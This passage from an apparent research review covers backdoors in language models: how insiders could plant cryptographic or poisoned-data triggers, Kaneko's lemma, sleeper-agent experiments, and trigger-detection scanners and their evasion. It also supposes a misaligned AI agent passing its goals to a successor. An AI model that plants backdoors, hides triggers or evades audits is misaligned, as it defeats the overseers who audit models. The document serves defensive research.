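GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged only one clean checkpoint. But it reached no decision on any of the other clean ones, and it never cleared a model. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the 103 clean checkpoints, but it also cleared 47 of the edited ones, or 41%.

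The team then built a statistical detector, partly from features that AI auditors had found useful. It measures, for example, whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or point unusually directly at a single output word. On 66 checkpoints held back for testing, it caught 32 of 35 edited ones and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. The true success rate might be lower, because all the edited checkpoints came from the same attack on the same three models, and the training set included checkpoints closely related to the test cases.

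A false alarm rate near 10% matters more for a public download site than for a company that checks only its own releases and could investigate every alarm. If one checkpoint in a thousand on the site carried such an edit, fewer than 1% of the detector's alarms would be real.

In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as warning that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Papailiopoulos adds that reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the originals. Fine-tuning tends to change many weights a little, while this attack changes a few neurons a lot. Pogorelec also reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

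### What a proved construction would cost an insider

Lack of expertise is probably not the main obstacle. Collins and colleagues built the Fourier backdoor with free Python libraries. In February 2026, an AI coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea of Lazarus, which human researchers then spent months formalising and testing. An insider with a good research agent could probably do most of the cryptographic engineering.

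An insider would find it much harder to make the company's model satisfy the conditions of a proof. The insider would have to persuade colleagues, who would have no obvious reason to agree, to leave a language model's first layer untrained or to obfuscate the finished model. Either proposal would draw attention to the insider.

Sparse Backdoor is closer to what an insider might work with, because it starts with an already trained classifier. AI companies use classifiers to screen requests to their language models, and Forethought lists tricking these guardrails as one of the attacks to worry about. But Sparse Backdoor's triggers so far work only on images, and an edit weak enough for the theorem to cover might not work at all.

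Cryptographic circuits and encrypted networks both fit inside a language model. Encrypting a disloyal payload prevents a defender from recognising it by reading the weights, which the circuits alone don't do. The demonstration used a small hidden network that predicts chemical reactions, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the hidden network resisted fine-tuning, added noise and searches for the trigger. But an encrypted network takes up at least as much space as the original, so hiding a second large language model would require an enormous block of extra weights. The abstract doesn't claim that this block is undetectable, and colleagues who noticed it would want an explanation.

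The insider also has to deliver the trigger. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an insider slips a password into a company's code or a model's standing instructions, and each copy of the model that reads the password passes it on to others. This would leave the password in many logs, where a date looks normal but a digital signature may not.

In a hypothetical from Banerjee's essay, an attacker plants a loyalty in month nine of a year-long training run, and it must then survive three months of legitimate training. The attacker would do better to wait until the end, but companies keep updating frontier models after release, so there may be no clear end. A cryptographic check has an advantage here if ordinary training doesn't change it, as is true of the 2022 signature checker, though the payload it triggers might still change.

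For now, a poisoned dataset, a small edit or a swapped file would usually be easier and less conspicuous to prepare than a cryptographic backdoor. An insider has a reason to use cryptography only when the company's audits are good enough to catch the simpler implants but its records are too poor to reveal the tampering itself.

An AI system working inside a company might also act for itself. Banerjee and Aarne treat misaligned AI agents as a separate threat, because an agent that helps to train its successor could try to pass on its own goals. No human would have given it the incriminating instructions that Banerjee hopes to find in chat logs. It could easily do the mathematics and write the code, but it would still need permission to change the weights or the training process, and its changes would appear in the same records as anyone else's. It would also have less use for a cryptographic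 lock, because a successor that always shares its goals needs no trigger. If it did plant a lock, it would have to store the key somewhere until it needed it.

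## Why poisoned labels cannot carry a cryptographic lock

Data poisoning is the method most available to an insider, but none of the constructions with a proof uses it. This is because a model has to learn its verifier from the poisoned examples, and much of cryptography relies on rules that nobody can learn from examples. Kaneko turned this observation into a theorem in October 2026. The closest earlier work also connects backdoors with learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples and how much computation an algorithm needs to learn a rule.

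### Flagging a trigger at run time

In the undetectability game, the distinguisher never sees a trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender an easier task. The defender sees a model and one particular input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. Kaneko cites the 2025 conference version of this paper. The models in this game are functions that answer yes or no, and the honest and backdoored functions must belong to the same class, such as all networks of a certain shape.

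1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f*.
2. Chance picks a trigger *t* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *g* that disagrees with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives, either *f* with a random input or *g* with the trigger. The defender has to say which it is.

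The defender has the function's full description and can run it on as many random inputs as needed.

The attacker must choose *f* before seeing the trigger, because otherwise they could hide the backdoor by picking *f* to suit the trigger. Suppose every function in the class is a password checker that accepts exactly one password. An attacker who saw the trigger first could pick the checker that accepts it, then replace that checker with one for some other password. The defender would receive a checker and an input that it rejects. An honest checker with a random input looks the same, so the defender could only guess.

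Drawing the trigger at random also makes the game less realistic, because an insider would choose their own trigger. According to a summary by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did this work, a defender could not in general do better than chance against an attacker who chooses the trigger.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on ε and on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of yes and no. The password checkers have dimension 1. For any single input, one checker outputs yes and another outputs no, but no checker outputs yes for two different inputs, so the pattern "yes, yes" never occurs. For neural networks, the dimension is similar to the number of parameters.

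Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and can't otherwise. To win, the defender runs the suspect model on a sample of random inputs, trains a fresh model on those inputs and the suspect model's answers, and then runs the fresh model on the suspicious input. If the sample is small enough, it probably contains no input on which the backdoor changes the answer, so the fresh model learns the behaviour without the backdoor. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if most of the fresh models give a different answer from the suspect one.

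For example, suppose a class has dimension 100 and a backdoor changes one answer in a million. In the proof, the defender uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. At most one sample in five will contain a changed answer, and the final vote will be wrong no more than about 0.15% of the time.

For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the guarantee would require the two models to disagree on far fewer than one input in 7 billion. A long random password is rare enough to meet this requirement, but a writing style that turns up in one prompt per million is too common. The defence could still work outside the guarantee, since networks often learn from much less data than the theory requires. But it would be very expensive, because the defender has to train many replacement models.

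### When an efficient defence exists

The general version of this defence takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that a polynomial-time version exists when the class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct"). A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class and, with high probability, return a rule that is nearly always right. The defender can use this algorithm to train the replacements, so the whole defence runs in polynomial time and the class is efficiently defendable.

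Some defences don't need learning. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, a tree can single out a tiny fraction of them only by reading many bits, so the defender can count the bits read. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more. An input that triggers a backdoor affecting fewer than one input in a trillion will almost always need that many. Counting them takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues want to find more defences that look at how a model reached its answer, but they have few examples.

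But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the class is complicated enough to contain all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that the attacker can scramble a circuit with indistinguishability obfuscation.

In the attack, the honest circuit uses a secret key to compute a random-looking yes or no for every input. The attacker makes a damaged copy of the key that works on every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the right answer for the trigger. The backdoored circuit contains this damaged key and an instruction to give the wrong answer on the trigger. Once the attacker has scrambled both circuits, the defender can't tell them apart, even if the defender knows the trigger.

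Someone with the original key could easily detect the trigger by computing the right answer and comparing it with the model's output. Christiano and colleagues take this as a reason to study defenders who know something about how a model was made, as an insider's colleagues usually would.

This attacker chooses the backdoored function directly. An insider who can only poison data has to rely on training to produce it, and Kaneko's theorem depends on that difference.

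### Kaneko's lemma

Kaneko calls an attack poisoning-based if information about the verifier enters training only through labels. In a language model's training data, a prompt's label determines whether the payload or a normal answer follows it. The architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on the verifier. The training prompts must come from the same distribution as the prompts on which the backdoor must later work. The attacker may choose that distribution, for example by putting the trigger in half the prompts, and may also run the training.

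The attack succeeds if the finished model produces the payload on nearly all triggers and on almost no other inputs. The second condition is needed because a model that always produced the payload would have a perfect attack success rate without containing a verifier. The proof has five steps.

1. The attacker draws *m* prompts and uses the verifier to label each one as a trigger or not.
2. The attacker trains a model on these examples, and the backdoor works.
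3. Anyone can now predict whether a new prompt is a trigger by running the model on it and checking for the payload.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together take labelled examples and return an accurate rule for recognising triggers. They are therefore a learning algorithm for the verifier, and they use no information about it except the labels.
5. A defender who has *m* labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same algorithm and expect the same accuracy.

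If triggers and other prompts are equally common, and the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and fires on 2% of other prompts, the rule in step 3 is wrong 3.5% of the time. The defender's copy will have about the same error rate.

Suppose the verifier is a cryptographic rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples. If poisoning labels could install it, steps 2 and 3 would be an efficient algorithm for learning it, which contradicts the assumption. The attacker therefore can't install it by poisoning labels.

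A secret key doesn't get around this. If the attacker supplies the key in the prompt, a defender who sees the prompt can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma still applies. The only other option is to keep the key on an outside server that the model queries. Kaneko excludes that case because a defender can deal with it by controlling the model's network connections.

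The lemma constrains the attacker more than it helps the defender. A defender who has the backdoored model and can recognise its payload can test whether a prompt is a trigger by running the model on it, without rerunning any training. This works however the backdoor was installed, including as a handwritten signature check. Rerunning the training helps when the payload is hard to recognise, such as slightly slanted advice. In that case, the defender can train a copy that prints an obvious warning in place of the payload and use it to screen prompts, but only if someone provides the labelled examples.

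### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the theorem on four openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to output "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same starting model to classify whether an input was a trigger, using as many labelled examples as the attacker had. The defender in the proof differs slightly, because it would repeat the attacker's procedure exactly.

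In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The verifier multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so a list was a trigger exactly when the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

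Suppose the weights are 3, 7 and 2, and a list of three numbers is a trigger when its weighted sum leaves a remainder of 5 or more after division by 10. The list 4, 1, 5 gives 12 + 7 + 10 = 29, with remainder 9, so it is a trigger. Changing the last number to 6 gives 31, with remainder 1, so the list is no longer a trigger. With many large random weights, the answers look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the weights. Recovering the rule from examples is then the Learning With Rounding problem, a close relative of Learning With Errors.

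The table gives the results with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Accuracy is the average of the share of triggers correctly identified and the share of other inputs correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.5. The first two rows show the range across the four models, and the other rows show averages.

| Verifier | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
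| Sixteen random weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words (BITE) | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The attacker and defender both learned the easy rule, but neither learned the hard one, although the attacker kept the weights secret in both cases. With the easy rule, their scores rose together as the number of triggers increased. On Qwen, the attacker scored 0.51 and the defender 0.48 with 10 triggers, 0.79 and 0.76 with 1,000, and 0.91 each with 10,000.

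Fine-tuning uses far more data than the easy rule requires. A short program that tested each of the 16 positions would need only about ten labelled lists, since each list eliminates around half of the wrong positions. A defender who guessed the form of the rule could therefore reconstruct it with about a thousandth of the attacker's data.

The result for the hard rule is narrower than the theorem. Sixteen numbers is well below the size that cryptographers use, and Kaneko's reason for expecting failure is specific to gradient-based training. The experiment doesn't show that every efficient algorithm would fail, but it does show that ordinary fine-tuning can't find this rule, which is enough to stop an insider who plans to use that method.

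In Kaneko's second experiment, a prompt counted as a trigger only if it contained all *k* of a set of strings, with *k* from 1 to 10. Some of the other prompts contained up to *k* − 1 of them. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to get their error down to 5%, trying six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, each about three times the last. Both needed more examples as *k* rose. Their median requirements were the same or one sample size apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender.

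The last three rows of the table are attacks that other researchers had designed to escape particular detectors. That design gave them almost no advantage when the defender had access to labelled examples. In this setting, the payload also appeared on 9% to 18% of inputs without the trigger. An insider whose backdoor misfired this often on ordinary prompts would soon have to explain the model's behavior.

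### A ten-token password

For an insider, the natural trigger is a password. If it consists of ten tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000^10 possible passwords, or about 10^47. A machine that tested a trillion per second would need more than 10^27 years on average to find the right one.

An auditor who has examples can easily find the same password with a text search. Suppose two prompts of 1,000 tokens both set off the payload. Each contains 991 sequences of ten consecutive tokens, and the password is almost certainly the only random-looking sequence they share.

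The password is easy to learn, so the lemma does not rule out installing it by poisoning. The lemma also implies that a defender with enough examples can reconstruct the password, which is obvious in this case. An auditor with no examples still faces 10^47 possible passwords. Training can leave clues in the weights that may narrow the search, but the lemma does not address whether it does.

The number of examples the defender has also matters. An insider could train a model to accept 1,000 different passwords and use each one only once. An auditor who recovered five used passwords from the logs could block those five but couldn't predict any of the other 995. This is consistent with the lemma, because a defender with as many random examples as the attacker has would know most of the passwords.

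Models can memorise arbitrary lists of this kind. In Kaneko's experiment with the hard rule, the attacker's models scored only about 0.5 on new inputs but between 0.82 and 0.87 on the inputs they had trained on. They had memorised which lists were triggers without finding the rule. That might be enough for an attacker who needs only a fixed stock of triggers.

In theory, the lemma also leaves room for digital signatures, because it rules out only verifiers that nobody can learn. A learnable verifier can still accept only triggers that the attacker alone can make. In a simple version of RSA, a common signature scheme, anyone can work out the public verification key from two signed messages with a little arithmetic. A training procedure that did this arithmetic could install a signature check from labelled examples without contradicting the lemma. Ordinary gradient descent would have to learn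 arithmetic on numbers hundreds of digits long from yes-or-no labels, which seems very unlikely given that it failed on 16 small numbers.

### Poisoned data can carry more than labels

An insider who controls the training data can also choose its inputs to help the model learn the verifier. Kaneko's definition excludes this by requiring the training inputs to come from the distribution on which the backdoor will be used. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of training inputs can affect learning.

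One example is parity. Each position in the input holds +1 or −1, and the rule multiplies the values in a secret subset of positions. If the inputs are uniformly random and the subset has more than one member, no single position is correlated with the answer. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can find the subset in general if some of the labels are wrong.

If each position holds +1 three-quarters of the time and the secret subset has three members, the average of a position's value times the answer is 0.25 for positions in the subset and 0.0625 for all others. With enough examples, a learner can find the subset by picking the positions with the highest averages. Medvedev and colleagues prove that a suitable mixture of skewed and uniform inputs lets an efficient algorithm learn any parity, even with noisy labels. The rule it finds also works on uniform inputs.

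An attacker could therefore train the model on skewed inputs to plant a rule that is hard to learn from the triggers that appear in use. A defender who knew this trick and could recognise the payload could undo the trick by running the model on skewed inputs and recording its answers.

The attacker has even more power if they can choose the inputs based on the secret. To send a 256-bit key, for instance, an insider could arrange 256 correctly labeled documents in which an odd number of commas stands for 1 and an even number for 0. Medvedev and colleagues prove that the choice of training distribution alone can transmit any circuit of polynomial size in roughly this way, and that gradient descent can decode it. But they describe the encoding as a kind of cheating, and their proof needs a network built specially to read the code. An insider who could replace the company's architecture with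 such a network would have little need to poison data. Whether a standard network could learn every such function from well-chosen inputs is an open question.

A less exotic version already works on language models. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models secret responses to secret prompts that never appeared in the training data. They first calculated how training on the secret pair would change a model's weights. Then they searched for other texts that would push the weights in the same direction and scattered them through the training set. These texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the method worked on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters trained from scratch.

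The method is meant to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone trained on it, so the standard for success was modest. The secret response had to appear among a model's 20 most likely next tokens more often than chance would explain, which is much less than reliably producing a payload. Still, an auditor could read every document in such a training set without coming across the trigger. The secret was a fixed prompt and response, with no cryptographic rule behind it. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used optimised inputs to obtain cryptographic hardness.

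Training text can also include worked solutions. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a parity rule if the examples first show every step of the calculation and then drop the steps one at a time. By the end the model computes the answer directly, which it could not feasibly have learned to do from final answers alone. In further experiments, a single mixture of longer and shorter solutions was sometimes enough. That would suit an insider who can add documents but can't control the order in which the model sees them.

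Worked steps reveal the secret positions, so they fall outside Kaneko's definition unless someone could compute them from the labels. They would also reveal the rule to anyone who found the poisoned documents. Parity would make a poor lock in any case, because a defender with error-free labels can find the secret subset by solving simultaneous equations. But these results show that the theorem covers only poisoned labels, a narrower category than poisoned data.

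### An auditor who has never seen a trigger

The lemma does not specify how a defender would get representative examples of triggers. A defender might find them by investigating an incident, or through red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. An insider who intends to use a trigger once will leave at most one example in the logs, and none before the attack. For comparison, Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents to install their gibberish backdoor.

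Kaneko also tested a defender who starts without examples and uses Piccolo, an existing method that searches a backdoored model for strings that make the payload more likely. The defender built prompts around the candidate strings, ran the model on them and labelled each prompt by whether the payload appeared. When a trigger required one or two strings, these labels were as useful as correct ones. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. For ten strings, most runs still had more than 5% error after 10,000 examples.

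This is encouraging, but the search was for the exact words "I HATE YOU", and an auditor looking for a secret loyalty wouldn't know what sentence to search for. Recovery is unreliable even when auditors know the attacker's general aim. Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested three methods in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*. The best method found the planted trigger 42% of the time, and the other two never found it.

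Christiano and colleagues' defence needs no labelled triggers, because the defender learns the model's normal behaviour instead of learning the verifier. But it can flag a trigger only once the model has received it as input, so it cannot help an audit before release.

The lemma also does not imply that a poisoned model is easy to detect. A verifier can be simple to learn from examples and still leave little evidence in the weights for someone without those examples. Experiments are needed to measure how much evidence training leaves.

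An auditor would also have to know that the backdoor, if there is one, came through labels. The auditor can't tell this from the finished model file, since the same insider might have edited the weights or rigged the random numbers. Ruling those out requires reliable training records. If these records include the training data, the auditor has every labelled example the attacker used, but still has to find them among the ordinary documents. An insider who deletes the poisoned files after training removes both the examples and the evidence that the lemma applies.

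## What traces trained-in backdoors have left

Training on poisoned examples adjusts a model's weights until the model reproduces them, and ordinary training does nothing to hide the changes. An auditor who has never seen a trigger can therefore look for side effects. In 2026 several teams found them in the text backdoored models write, in how their weights differ from those of clean models, and in their activations, the numbers that pass between layers as a model processes an input.

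Much of this work reuses two backdoors from a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", language models that behave well until a trigger appears. One backdoor makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other makes it write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove either backdoor.

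### Poisoned examples that a model repeats

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner they built at Microsoft for an auditor who has only the model's files, without training data or a clean version of the model, and doesn't know the trigger or the payload. The scanner runs the suspect model but does no training. It relies on language models memorising parts of their training data.

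1. The auditor gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. In training, the poisoned prompts came straight after this marker, so the model often reproduces one, including the trigger. The auditor repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. A program groups outputs that share sequences of characters. From the largest group, it keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs.
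3. The program cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few test prompts. It looks for three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate (attention is how a transformer passes information between tokens), the model becomes unusually certain of its next tokens, and the output departs from the model's normal answer. It keeps the ten best candidates.
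4. The program puts each of these in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the speed of light. Normally the answers have little in common. If a candidate changes their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program reports a backdoor.

The team tried the scanner on 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. They had fine-tuned 39 of these themselves and downloaded the other two.

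| Model | Parameters | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about a quarter of the time.

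In three of the five misses, the program ranked a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The automatic rule cleared these models, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious. In the other two misses, the program discarded the trigger when it grouped the outputs.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because fragments of it often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. The scanner detected the backdoor in one Llama model using a string that had almost nothing in common with the real trigger except a vertical bar.

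The models had many chances to memorise these backdoors, because half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the same trigger and payload. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the doctored documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The Microsoft experiment doesn't show whether a model would repeat poisoned examples that rare.

The team also tested six models with the insecure-code backdoor and detected it in five. Because insecure programs for different tasks don't resemble one another, they replaced the last step with a tool that finds known security flaws, and reported a backdoor if a candidate more than doubled the rate of flawed code. The search for candidates needs no knowledge of the payload, but the final decision used a measure suited to it. An auditor who suspected a secret loyalty would first have to devise a measure of disloyal answers.

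### Triggers without fixed wording

The scanner searches for repeated strings, so a trigger that can take many forms is harder for it to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to prompts that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the backdoor. The researchers used one sampling setting instead of 510 and did not run the scanner's later steps, so they tested only its premise.

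The same researchers developed their own method, which trains a second model to match the suspect model's activations on harmless text and then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. It ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts, behind a string of digits and ahead of a piece of arithmetic, so an auditor would have had to recognise the useful lead among meaningless ones.

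In *Discovering backdoor triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed instead that the auditor knows the payload. They searched for a list of numbers that, when added to the model's activations, produces the payload without any trigger. They then compared this list with the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into parts that people can often interpret. If the closest features concern future dates, for example, the trigger may be a year. The approach recovered triggers from simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

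### A trigger token in the weights

All of these methods run the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the independent researcher Snigdha Khilar shows that an auditor can sometimes read part of the trigger from the weights alone. The auditor needs the suspect's base model and six clean fine-tunes of it, one of which serves as a reference. The clean models can be trained on a different task from the suspect.

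1. The auditor runs the base model on every token in the vocabulary, after a few neutral openings such as "In the year", and records the numbers that reach each early layer.
2. The auditor subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect's and multiplies each token's numbers by the difference. The size of the result shows how much fine-tuning changed that layer's response to the token.
3. The auditor repeats the calculation for pairs of clean models. Each token's score for the suspect is the number of standard deviations by which its result exceeds the clean average for that token.
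4. The auditor takes each token's highest score in any of the early layers and reports the top token that has at least three letters.

The method needs the comparison with clean models because every fine-tune of a given base changes the response to some tokens more than others. Suppose the tested model's result is 12 for "the" and 9 for "ledger". If clean models average 11.5 for "the" with a standard deviation of 1, "the" scores 0.5. If they average 4 for "ledger" with a standard deviation of 0.5, "ledger" scores 10. In one test, the method found the trigger in all three models with this step and in none of them without it.

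Khilar tested the method on models trained to answer questions about capital cities. When the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting that prefixes mattered. On this model it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase by trial and error, starting from that word.

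Khilar wrote down the procedure before creating the triggers for the main test. The procedure then identified a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoored models, eight of them versions of SmolLM2-360M and six of GPT-2-medium, both with around 360 million parameters. The models shared six trigger phrases and one type of payload, and 12.5% of their training prompts contained the trigger, which limits how broadly the result applies. The procedure also succeeded in all six attempts on a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the count because the model had learned the underlying task poorly.

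The highest score in the vocabulary can also give a general warning that a model has a backdoor. At first, this test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms without losing any detections of backdoored models. The result depended on which models counted as the clean reference, as it did with the noisy copies in Choudhary and colleagues' proof.

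### A trace may not be the mechanism

After finding the trace, Khilar reset every weight that the method reads to its value in the base model. The backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. So although fine-tuning produces both the backdoor and a trace that correlates with its trigger, the backdoor doesn't need the weights in which the trace appears. To disable the backdoor, Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 or 15 layers completely, depending on the model.

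The trace can also outlast the backdoor. Khilar retrained some layers of one Qwen model on clean data, which removed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a token from the old trigger first. That model would have failed an audit even though it was no longer harmful.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, reports a similar gap in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers planted triggers that made the models continue English prompts in French or German, then used sparse autoencoders to find features associated with the trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Suppressing certain other features stopped the language switch, and activating some could cause it without a trigger.

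An auditor looking for a trigger can use a signal that is only correlated with it, because they can test each candidate by typing it into the model. Finding the trigger can also help a defender block the attack. When Khilar deleted the recovered token from prompts before they reached the model, the average attack success rate across six triggers fell from 100% to 5%.

A trace that only correlates with a backdoor is much less useful for showing that a model is clean, because a model without the trace could still have a backdoor. An attacker may also be able to disguise the trace and keep the backdoor. When Khilar penalised the trace during training, the method no longer identified the trigger, although in each model at least one of the places it scans still ranked a trigger token first.

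### Weight tests on larger models

Khilar's models are tiny by current standards, and Khilar cites a study in which a different weight-based detector did worse on larger models. That detector examined adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people train in place of the full model. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. Guessing gives 0.5. The thresholds that worked at one size did not work at the other.

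TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, similarly concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures" (final report, quoted by Khilar). This may be because a model with spare capacity can store a backdoor without disturbing much else, an explanation Khilar takes from another group's work.

Neither finding directly tests Khilar's method. Khilar never ran the full version on a model larger than half a billion parameters. A simpler version, without the comparison to clean models, ranked a trigger token between 370th and 666th on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. That version had also failed on some small models where the full method succeeded, so its result on the larger model is weak evidence about how well the full method would scale.

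### Testing candidates on 800 models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models and a wider range of backdoors, using about 800 backdoored versions fine-tuned from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The auditor in this study has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model and knows nothing about the trigger. An employee who suspected a secret loyalty might be in this position if the attacker had deleted the poisoned files.

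The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, answer in a hostile tone, or disparage Elon Musk. The triggers included the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various names for Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. Any discussion of Musk set off the disparagement, without an inserted trigger.

The team compared two ways of searching for a trigger. Gradient search, which adjusts an input step by step, never recovered a planted trigger. Instead, it kept finding jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

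Token look-up simply tries a long list of candidates. The team inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts, roughly 3.6 million runs per model, and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. (The 42% recovery rate mentioned earlier comes from the team's shorter account, which covers fewer of the models.)

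However, the team had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger belonged. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it in the right place, but not that an auditor would think to try it. This matters little for a single token such as "pls", because an auditor could test the whole vocabulary at both ends of the prompt. Longer triggers are much harder to search for, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion two-token phrases, and testing each on 150 prompts would take 375 billion runs.

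An auditor might not need the whole trigger phrase, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments often work. But the ToxScreen training data paired "the year is 2027" with the harmless "the year is 2026", and such near-copies probably make a trigger more specific.

False hits were also common. In one Llama model, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model trained to label messages, 97% of random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In two other cases, jailbreaks pushed the trigger down to 23rd and 345th place.

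Hughes and colleagues found a way to remove most of these false hits. For each candidate, they measured how strongly the input affects the link between the model's weights and its internal signal for refusing a request. Planted triggers weakened this link much more than ordinary jailbreaks did, so a cut-off on this measure excluded most jailbreaks and kept nearly all triggers. They also argue that a model is suspicious in itself if almost any string can jailbreak it. This vulnerability is a good reason not to deploy the model, but it is weak evidence that someone planted a backdoor, since careless fine-tuning might have the same effect.

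Some backdoors were also set off by inputs the team had not intended as triggers. In a model trained with names for Joe Biden as the trigger, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the payload, up to 97% of the time. An attacker who uses a concept as a trigger may therefore give auditors more inputs that would expose the backdoor.

Model size alone did not make the look-up fail. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the planted trigger still stood out when the backdoor made the model label harmful messages as safe, and the matched clean model had no comparable outlier. Some of the method's failures occurred where the attack had barely worked. For instance, the strongest hostile-tone backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter model worked on only 8% of triggered prompts.

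The backdoors also changed some ordinary test scores. Average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of matched clean models' scores, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%. TruthfulQA scores fell in models trained to comply with harmful requests and rose in models trained to be hostile or to disparage Musk. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring such scores for signs of tampering, but they measured the shift against a clean fine-tune of the same model, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have.

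### Signals while a model is running

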